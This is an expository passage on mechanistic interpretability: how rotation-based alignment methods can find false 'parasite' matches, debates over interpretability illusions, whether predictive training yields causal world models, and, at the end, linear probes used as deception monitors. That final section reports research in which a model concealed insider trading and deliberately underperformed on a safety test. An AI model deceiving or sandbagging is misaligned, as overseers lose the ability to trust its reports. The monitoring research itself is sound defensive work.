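Restricting alignment maps to rotations avoids the theorem about arbitrary maps, but a rotation can still make a network appear to use a variable it doesn't use. This needs only one direction along which the inputs differ and another that affects the output. Swapping values along a direction between the two makes the difference in input change the output, even if the network never uses that difference to compute its output.

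### How gender can seem to control a verb

The language model with the inert gender neuron is the simplest case. Suppose one of its layers has just two numbers, $(g, n)$. $g$ is that neuron's activation, −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. $n$ encodes grammatical number, and the model writes a plural verb when $n$ is positive. "The man next to the counter" produces $(-1, -0.4)$ and "The woman next to the counter" produces $(1, -0.4)$, so the model continues both with "is".

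Someone now proposes an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. DAS searches for a direction that fits and finds $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, at 45 degrees to both axes. With the man as base and the woman as source, the swap gives

$$h^{*} = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b)\cdot v\big)\,v = (-1, -0.4) + (1, 1) = (0,\; 0.6)$$

Because $n$ is now positive, the model writes "are", as the algorithm requires. The opposite swap gives $(0, -1.4)$, so the model writes "is", which is also correct. IIA on pairs of a man and a woman is therefore 100%, although replacing "man" with "woman" in the text never changes the verb. Swapping $g$ alone would not have changed the verb, nor would swapping $n$ alone, since both sentences have the same $n$. Swapping along the diagonal direction changes it by adding half of the difference in gender to $n$.

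A researcher could rule out this algorithm without any intervention, because it predicts the ungrammatical "The woman next to the counter are". False matches are more dangerous when the algorithm gives the right answers on ordinary inputs, because researchers then can't detect them from behaviour alone.

### The subspace illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found matches of this kind in GPT-2 and called them interpretability illusions. Their version combines a disconnected direction, which varies between inputs but does not affect later computation, with a dormant direction, which could change the output but barely varies on real inputs.

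A toy network copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units with the values $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, and since $h_2$ is always 0, only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, replacing the base's $h_3$ with the source's changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But replacing only the component along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden values to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again 5.

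In GPT-2 Small, they studied indirect-object identification and used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the two names. They searched the hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP compresses its 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on its output. So they removed the part of the direction that has no effect and repeated the swap. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the other name on average.

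| What they swapped | Preference removed | After dropping the ignored part |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

A single direction in the MLP removed nearly half the preference, while swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Most of that direction's effect vanished along with the ignored part. The residual-stream direction kept nine-tenths of its effect. (Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so there they dropped the part that three attention heads central to the task ignore.)

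Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. They expect such directions in any MLP layer that sits between two components exchanging information through the residual stream, whether or not the layer takes part.

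The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had found little evidence of them. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a standard method for editing MLP weights is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction. Without the ignored part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect.

### Whether ignored directions matter

The developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but not the test. Split a direction into the part that later weights ignore and the part that affects them:

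$$v = v_{\text{ignored}} + v_{\text{effective}}$$

Makelov and colleagues expect a faithful direction to work about as well without $v_{\text{ignored}}$, and treat a large drop in performance as evidence of an illusion. Wu and colleagues reply that a faithful direction can have a large ignored part, because the directions in which a layer's activations vary on real inputs need not be perpendicular to the directions that later weights ignore. They regard this overlap as an ordinary fact about the network's geometry, which a good method should be able to find.

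Their example is $h_3$ in the toy network, which both sides consider faithful. Its effective part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along that vector without rescaling it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. Rescaling the vector to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, restores the full effect and moves the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss of effect larger.

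But the test fails even with rescaling. Only one direction in the toy network, $(0, 2, 1)$, affects the output, and removing the part of any candidate that has no effect on the output leaves that same direction. With rescaling, the misleading diagonal therefore keeps its whole effect too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, twice as much as $h_3$. So the test cannot identify the faithful direction in this network, though not quite for the reason Wu and colleagues give. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 directions.

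Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. A preference can fall by half without changing any answer, as when a probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to such a preference, so a component that removes half of it matters. Their experiments on recalling facts are more open to criticism, because they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Success therefore shows only that the direction can produce the source's answer.

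Makelov and colleagues concede that calling a direction illusory presupposes some account of the true mechanism. In the toy network, rotating the hidden units lets the misleading direction take over the role of $h_3$. For GPT-2, they argue that MLP layers and attention heads are natural units, and that it is implausible for every MLP layer between two communicating components to carry the information in subspaces that cancel out. Wu and colleagues are right that overlap with ignored directions doesn't discredit a match. But random weights yield an MLP direction that works even better than the one found in GPT-2, so it is hard to call the latter a discovery about what GPT-2 learned.

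### Activations that natural inputs never produce

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the illusion as one case of a wider problem, which is that interventions often produce activations that no ordinary input would. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc. With enough pairs, this happens for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues measured such departures for three common methods: adding the difference between two average activations, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS.

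They consider a departure harmless to many claims if the later computation would give the same result without it. In the worked example, the swap leaves $g$ at 0, a value that no subject produces, but this has no effect because nothing takes $g$ as input. However, a change that doesn't affect the final answer may still alter a layer in between, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

Harmful departures activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B with three hidden units, one of which stays at zero on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network classify both B inputs as A. Both outputs fit the hypothesis, but only one results from a unit that natural A inputs also activate. The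 other results from the unit that is inactive on natural inputs, so it fits for the wrong reason.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the patched input stays in class A until a separate context value passes 0.75, and then moves to an unrelated class C. Natural inputs don't reach class C until that value passes 1. Testing the patch only in contexts below 0.75 would miss this.

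To reduce such departures, they added a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, alignments that departed further from natural activations transferred less well to new classes, and the size of the departure accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer. Smaller departures lower the risk of hidden pathways but don't remove it, and the team has no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

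### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, describes false matches that need neither an ignored direction nor a dormant one. A parasite feature links a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, to a steering direction, which changes the output, although the network handles the two independently. In the two-number network, dropping the ignored part exposes the false match because only $n$ remains. A real language model might have no ignored part to drop, since a gender direction may help it choose between "he" and "she", and it uses the number direction all the time.

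The definition depends on what "independently" means, which Sutter and colleagues leave partly informal. One sign of independence they offer is that the properties are unrelated in the data, as a subject's gender and a verb's number are in English. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction does not shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output.

Their main theorem covers all invertible linear maps, which can stretch activations as well as rotate them. A swap of one coordinate then has the form

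$$h^{*} = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w$$

where $r$ is the direction along which the map measures the difference between source and base, and $w$ is the direction in which it moves the base. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same. In other linear maps they can differ, as long as $r \cdot w = 1$. In the two-number network, $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, \lambda)$ would add $\lambda$ times the gender difference to $n$.

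The theorem says that a linear map can match the network to the false algorithm under three assumptions:

1. A steering direction exists. The output is of one kind whenever the value along this direction is above a threshold $t$, and of the other kind whenever it is below $-t$.
2. A discriminative direction exists. Its value is above some positive number $d$ for every input with the property and below $-d$ for every input without it.
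3. The inputs are well enough separated. The two directions must not be parallel, and

$$\frac{M + t}{2d} < \frac{G}{S}$$

Here $M$ is the largest absolute value of a natural activation along the steering direction, $G$ is the smallest distance between a natural activation and the steering threshold, and $S$ is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

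The inequality guarantees that some $\lambda$ is large enough for a difference in gender to change the verb, but small enough that differences among women, or among men, do not change it. Suppose singular subjects have $n = -3$ instead of −0.4, the threshold is practically zero, and $g$ varies between 0.9 and 1.1 for women and between −1.1 and −0.9 for men. Then $\lambda$ must be between $3/1.8 \approx 1.7$ and $3/0.2 = 15$, so $\lambda = 2$ works.

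The 45-degree rotation would fail here, because it adds only about 1 to $n$. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the classes to lie much further apart, because a rotation cannot amplify a difference.

The proof also assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, because swaps within a class leave the output unchanged. That assumption holds for a network that can add but not for the gender-to-number algorithm, so the evidence for that task comes from the experiment, not the theorem.

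### Parasites in Pythia and Llama

Sutter and colleagues searched for false matches with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole layer, stretches the plane of the first two coordinates, and swaps one of them.

For the gender-to-number task, the map was trained on 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects, so that a feminine source would make Pythia-1b favor a plural verb. It worked on held-out sentences across many layers, while plain rotations had a weaker effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best stretched map multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17, and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied them by roughly 12. Rotation, the standard method, may therefore find false matches too.

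Two-digit addition is the more worrying case because researchers had seriously proposed the carry variable. *MIB* includes an algorithm that adds 27 and 64 by storing a carried 1 from the units column. Adding 18 and 11 gives a carry of 0, so replacing the 1 with that 0 should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model solves over 99% of such problems. The stretched map found it at layer 20, which would count as a success by the usual IIA standard.

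Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by other amounts. This worked for every number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 3 because of a carry, so the success with 10 is not evidence that Llama uses a carry variable. It isn't evidence against one either, because a network that did use a carry would also have a direction separating problems with a carry from those without, and the map could link that direction to a change of 3. Sutter and colleagues add that Llama might represent the carry non-linearly.

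### Checking a match

Flagging swaps that take the network far from its natural activations can miss false matches. In the two-number network, suppose "The women next to the counter" produces $(1, 0.4)$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, swapping the woman's gender into the man's sentence also gives $(1, 0.4)$. No measure of distance could flag this activation, because a natural sentence produces it.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested such checks by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, and switching them off revealed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of distance from natural activations picked out those interventions with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. Interventions that succeeded through a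 planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than genuine successes did.

Liu and Chen did better by looking at later layers. They forced each later neuron to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The check would miss the swap that ends at $(1, 0.4)$, because everything after that layer is exactly as it would be for "The women".

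Their results also show how readily DAS finds such pathways. When the more visible kind was planted, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on it. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. However, the same check detected at most 2.6% of successes that used the less visible pathways, so the low rate is weak evidence about how common those are.

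Another check is to plot how the output changes as test prompts are moved to each point of the plane the linear map found. Sutter and colleagues did this for both parasites and found that the two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces matching verbs. The plot is clear, but it covers only two dimensions in one layer. If Llama kept a second copy of the carry elsewhere, moving the first might change nothing even though the model used both. A less tidy plot wouldn't prove that a match is genuine either, because two directions can interact in a way that the network normally offsets.

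Deleting a subspace tests whether the network needs it. Deleting the plane found for the carry lowered Llama's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average (± 0.13 points). This is strong evidence that the plane isn't essential for addition, but later components may have compensated for the loss, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

Removing the steering direction can also lead to the opposite error, because that direction may have a real function in the model. In the two-number network, deleting the diagonal changes the man's activations from $(-1, -0.4)$ to $(-0.3, 0.3)$, and the verb becomes "are". A researcher might conclude that the model needs the gender-to-number feature, but the verb changed because the deletion damaged the model's ordinary representation of number.

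Wu and colleagues recommend testing matches on new inputs, which exposes directions that fit only a few examples. But parasites can also transfer to new inputs. In another experiment, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant." Sutter and colleagues trained a map that made the noun's topic, entertainment or food, control the answer. The map still worked when every noun and adjective was new, multiplying the odds of the intended answer by about 37. A parasite will transfer wherever its two directions keep their roles. New inputs can therefore expose it only if the proposed algorithm predicts an effect there that the steering direction wouldn't produce.

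## Whether prediction teaches a network the causal structure of the world

We can correctly describe a network's computation without knowing whether the network represents the process that produced its training data. Training rewards only accurate predictions, so a network has to learn the world's causal structure only as far as those predictions require.

### Opposite causes, identical data

Let $X$ and $Y$ be variables that each equal 1 half the time and match 90% of the time. Both are 1 in 45% of cases, both are 0 in 45%, and they differ in 10%. These data could come from tossing a fair coin for $X$ and copying the result to $Y$ with a 10% chance of error, or from tossing the coin for $Y$ and copying the result to $X$ with the same chance of error. A network that learns either process reaches the same loss, about 1.47 bits per pair, the lowest possible. More data wouldn't help distinguish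 the two processes, because they produce each pair of values with the same frequency.

They disagree as soon as someone sets $Y$ to 1:

$$P(X=1 \mid do(Y=1)) = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } X \text{ causes } Y \\ 0.9 & \text{if } Y \text{ causes } X \end{cases}$$

A hidden common cause also fits. If $X$ and $Y$ each independently copy an unseen coin toss correctly about 94.7% of the time, they again agree 90% of the time, but setting either one leaves the other at 50%.

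This becomes a practical problem when conditions change, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Suppose $Y$ is a disease, $X$ is a symptom, and a hospital starts curing every patient of the disease. If the disease causes the symptom, 10% of patients will still have the symptom, but if the symptom causes the disease, half of them will. A classifier can fit the old records perfectly without containing any information about which will happen. Records from after the change would show which causal direction is right, even without diagnoses, because they show how common the symptom has become.

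### Variables hidden behind the data

Most data don't list the causal variables. A photograph is a grid of pixel values, and a network has to learn that the brightness of the light and the size of an object are separate variables. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that nobody can recover such hidden variables from observations without assuming extra structure.

A simple case shows why. Let brightness $z_1$ and size $z_2$ be independent, each with a standard bell-curve distribution, and let an unknown function $g$ turn them into a picture, $x = g(z_1, z_2)$. Define

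$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent with the same bell-curve distribution, and another function turns them into the same pictures. A network that represents $u_1$ and $u_2$ can therefore fit the data as well as one that represents brightness and size, but changing $u_1$ alone changes both brightness and size. The same problem arises with other continuous distributions, because one can rescale any continuous variable to follow a bell curve as long as $g$ may be nonlinear. The freedom to remix an autoencoder's features is a case of this problem.

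Causal representation learning studies what extra information removes this freedom. One kind is paired samples. Suppose two pictures show the same scene, except that the object is larger by $d$ in the second. The true variables change by $(0, d)$, and the remixed ones change by $(d/\sqrt{2}, -d/\sqrt{2})$. If we know that each pair differs in just one variable, and the pairs cover all the variables, we can rule out the remixed version.

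Interventions help for a similar reason. If someone photographs many scenes with the size fixed at its average, $z_2$ is always 0 and $z_1$ varies as before. The remixed variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ then become equal, so a change to one original variable looks like a change to the relation between two. Joshi and colleagues explain that the proofs typically need several different interventions, and that these identify the variables up to harmless differences in order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of paired texts, no method of this kind will separate them.

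In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues apply the idea to the concepts behind a language model's answers. Their running example is a model that reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns six figures. It answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on gender. They assume that changing any one concept alone can turn some kind of answer into another. With a further assumption about how concepts and answers are related, this identifies the concepts up to order and scale.

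Predictive fit contributed little in their synthetic tests. When a nonlinear function mixed two known factors, an ordinary autoencoder kept all the information about them (1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1) but did not separate them at all (0.0). Their method scored 1.0 for information and 0.90 for separation. With three factors, the autoencoder scored 0.51 for separation and their method scored 0.89. However, they generated these data to satisfy their assumption, which they say cannot be verified in their case study of why a real model refuses requests.

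### Othello-GPT's board

For Othello-GPT, the board is a hidden variable of this kind. Richens and Everitt note that when Kenneth Li and colleagues edited the board in its activations, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even for boards outside the training distribution. In ordinary games, the state of one square gives clues about others, and a network could choose many legal moves from such regularities. Those regularities would help little on a board that ordinary play doesn't produce.

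Neel Nanda later found that the network encodes the board linearly, though not in terms of black and white. The linear code records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. Let $m$ be $+1$ for that player's pieces and $-1$ for the opponent's, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. A piece is black when

$$m \cdot t = +1$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives their product, so a linear probe for "black" can fail even when the network encodes the board linearly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, count this as a weakness of probes, because the results depend on which of two equivalent descriptions of the board the researcher picks.

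### A street map from taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal next moves are weak evidence that a network has learned the rules of its world. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

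They then trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consists of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model was trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths calculated after randomly changing the length of each street, and a third on random walks.

Three tests measured whether a model had a coherent map. The compression score measures whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination still ahead, as it should if its map is coherent. The distinction score measures whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one route but not after another that ends somewhere else. The detour test replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and measured whether it still completed a valid route.

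| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the position | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

All three models score very well on the two standard tests, shown in the second and third columns (the 100% figures are rounded). The shortest-path model also found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But with one detour in every hundred turns, almost a third of its routes failed.

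Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They kept the real intersections and added new streets only where a route required them. Even the random-walk model's map was a tangle, with streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. Random errors didn't explain this, because corrupting routes from the true map at the model's own error rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan.

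The same scores separated two versions of Othello-GPT that performed about equally on the standard tests. The version trained on synthetic games scored well and played almost perfectly through detours. The other was trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, this version usually treated them differently, and its play broke down as soon as detours began.

### A reply on the taxi model

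Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and concluded that it has a highly faithful map after all. They computed a direction for each intersection by subtracting the overall average activation from the average activation there. They then tried to "teleport" the taxi when it was one move from its goal. They subtracted the direction for its actual position and added the direction for another intersection, also one move from the goal but on a different side. The model chose the move that would reach the goal from the new position in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with 8% when they used the directions of random intersections.

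Streets were harder to recover than intersections. When the researchers inserted an intersection's direction and gave the model a move, the direction that grew most belonged to the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. Linear probes did better, identifying the correct next intersection for 89% of legal moves at intersections they had not been trained on.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the poor appearance of the implied map to the way the model represents the taxi's position. The directions for some 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activation space and overlap. Late in a long ride with the goal still far away, a situation that almost never occurs in training, the signal for the true position weakens, and the direction for another intersection can become the strongest. The model may then choose a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's real position.

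This also changes what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues could decode the correct shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs of routes to the same place, including the 94 that failed the compression test. The failures came later, during the long continuations. Moving the goal farther away without changing the two routes lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17.

The reply is partly convincing about the random-walk model. Adding the correct position to the activations after every move raised success on the hardest detour test only from 63% to 72%, so either the repair was incomplete or something else also goes wrong. The reply doesn't work for the other two models, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode fewer than one intersection in five. Their probes recovered 24% of streets in the shortest-path model and 12% in the noisy one. Both models represent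 the direction of the goal and use it to steer, which may be why they plan routes so well without much of a map.

A network may learn more from random walks than from shortest paths because random walks resemble experiments. They show where every turn leads, not only the turns that a good driver would take. But the difference could also come from the amount of training data, since the random-walk model trained on 91 million routes, the noisy one on 31 million and the shortest-path one on 2.9 million.

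### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planetary motion in 2025. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 means that predictions explain all the variation). They wanted to know whether it had also learned the law that produced the orbits, by which the force between the sun and a planet is

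$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

They fine-tuned the network to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities learned the forces well, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

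Fine-tuning measures what a network readily learns from new examples, and Vafa and colleagues say explicitly that they are testing it as a learner. A network could use a variable in its original task and still fail to build on it during fine-tuning. For example, on new tasks defined by the board, their Othello transformer was no more consistent across different move sequences leading to the same board than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). When they fine-tuned models to output the board, the predicted board often contained errors but still allowed the correct set of legal next moves. They conclude that the models tend to group boards by which moves are legal next.

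Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping of intersections in the taxi model, but alongside a detailed map. They think the grouping even helps, since confusing two intersections matters little if the same moves are legal at both.

In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure on orbits. They found that the original network represented space poorly. It had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. The researchers trained new transformers on plain numbers instead and added noise to the past positions, so that the networks learned to correct their own errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

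In networks that used 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost exactly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In networks that used only two, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of 0.999. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described the orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted long stretches of orbit better.

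The ellipse therefore has the better predictive fit on undisturbed orbits. The two accounts differ under intervention, as $X$ and $Y$ did. If something knocked a planet off course, a network that fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions would go on using positions from the old orbit, while one that computed the force from the current position would need only two new observations to recover. Liu and colleagues speculate that mechanistic models will generalise better in such cases.

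Their evidence for Newtonian networks is also weaker than it looks, because it consists of probes. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the positions $\vec{r}$ of a planet satisfy

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} - 2\vec{r}_t + \vec{r}_{t-1} \approx (\Delta t)^2\, \vec{a}_t$$

where $\vec{a}_t$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A weighted sum of an accurate prediction and the two positions behind it therefore gives the force, however the network arrived at the prediction. A better test would change the supposed force in the activations and check that the planet's next position shifts by the right amount.

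### What adaptable agents must have learned

None of these networks had to cope with much change during training. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that can cope with a great deal of change. It makes a decision based on what it observes and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. If its decisions remain optimal after every intervention in a large class, one can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities from those decisions alone.

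For example, suppose the agent earns a point for correctly guessing $X$, one of the two variables that agree 90% of the time. We tell it that someone will set $Y$ to 1 with probability $p$, and will otherwise set $X$ to 0. If $Y$ causes $X$, then $X$ is 1 with probability $0.9p$, so the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when $p$ passes about 0.56. If $X$ causes $Y$, the probability is $0.5p$, and guessing 1 is never the better choice. We learn the direction and strength of the causal link by varying $p$ and noting where the agent's guess switches.

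The theorem needs strong premises:

1. The agent knows which intervention has taken place and decides well after all of them. They include interventions on every variable in the environment, even those it cannot observe, and random mixtures of interventions.
2. Its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the payoff. Classifying an image meets this condition, but driving a taxi does not.
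3. The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Otherwise an agent could always do the same thing.

The reconstruction covers only variables that influence the payoff, and it can fail in rare, finely tuned environments. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the recovered probabilities have errors proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the theorem to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

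Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe all of them, every state is reachable from every other, and the rules don't change over time. For every goal made up of at most $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. One can then estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

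$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, this is about 7.5 percentage points.

The method gives the agent a bet as its goal. With its first move, the agent declares whether at most $k$ or more than $k$ of 100 attempts at an action will succeed. It then makes the attempts, and it achieves the goal if the declaration was correct. If the action succeeds 70% of the time, a capable agent switches its declaration when $k$ is near 70. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes never faces such a bet, and Richens and colleagues prove that its behaviour need not reveal anything about how likely an action is to succeed.

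This theorem yields less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. It recovers the effects of the agent's actions, but if two features of the same state always change together, it can't determine which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

Two papers from 2026 relax the premises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, covers agents that act partly at random or cannot observe the whole state, and requires success on far fewer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good performance on average, whereas Richens and colleagues proved their bound for agents that do well on every goal. If an agent's actions count as interventions, its behaviour reveals their effects, the second of Pearl's rungs,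 but in general it doesn't reveal counterfactuals, the third. Suppose two actions each win half the time, and an agent loses with one. If the same hidden coin toss decides both, the other action would have won if the two bet on opposite sides, but not if they bet on the same side. Nothing the agent experiences distinguishes these two cases.

These results establish that an observer could work out a model of the world from the agent's behaviour. Like the theorem that a transformer's activations determine its input, they concern information. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses such a model to plan, and the proofs do not identify a layer or direction that holds it. Identifying one still requires a probe or an intervention on the activations.

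### Which networks meet the premises

The taxi models come closest to the setting of the 2025 theorem. Manhattan has finitely many intersections, the list of turns determines the taxi's position, and the models receive a destination as their goal. Because the streets don't change, every $P$ is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. Any agent with a guaranteed chance of success on all multi-step goals would therefore have to encode the exact map. No taxi model has that guarantee. The two trained on shortest paths fail under modest detours, and even the random-walk model, which reaches its destination on 81% of long trips, has never had to pursue a goal like crossing one intersection 50 times.

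The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent that fails lacks a good map. Richens and colleagues say that probes may find a world model in an agent that plans too badly for their method to work. If Beckmann and colleagues are right, the random-walk model is a similar case, except that it fails because it loses track of its position, not because it plans badly.

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves and pursues no goal, so the 2025 theorem doesn't apply to it. Its predictions could count as decisions under the 2024 theorem, but its input is a list of moves, which can't show that someone has flipped a piece, so researchers edit its activations instead. Richens and colleagues warn that using edits this way risks circularity, because assuming that an agent responds correctly to interventions on its world model is close to assuming that the model is causal. The objection has less force when researchers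 measure the responses, as they did for Othello-GPT, but it still applies to the assumption that the network would respond as well to edits that nobody has tried.

The orbit network is the furthest from meeting the premises of the 2024 theorem. It takes no actions, and its tests used new solar systems drawn from the same distribution as its training data. For the theorem to apply, the network would have to keep predicting well after someone pushed a planet off its path or changed the sun's mass mid-orbit, and its training data contained no such events.

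## Which criterion suits monitoring, editing and explanation

A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law is good enough for printing a table of where the planets will be next month. It is a poor basis for planning how to push an asteroid off course. Cases like this suggest that the choice between predictive fit and causal tests depends on what someone wants to do with a description. For interpretability, the argument runs as follows:

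1. A description of a network is good enough if it supports the decisions that someone needs to make with it.
2. A monitor only has to raise the alarm at the right times, so it needs reliable prediction and nothing more.
3. An edit has to change one behaviour and leave the others alone, so it needs a working handle, meaning a part of the network that one can change with known effects.
4. An explanation has to say why the network did what it did, so it needs the mechanism.
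5. Therefore no single criterion suits all three purposes.

The first premise is more a choice of standard than a factual claim, and someone who only wants to know what is true of a network can reject it. Evidence can count for or against the next three.

### Probes as monitors

A monitor watches a model as it runs and flags responses that need attention. Using a linear probe as the monitor adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. In Gemma-2-2B, scoring one token takes 2,304 multiplications, one for each number in the layer. Running a second model of the same size on the token would take more than two billion.

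In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple contrasts, such as instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on more realistic cases in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

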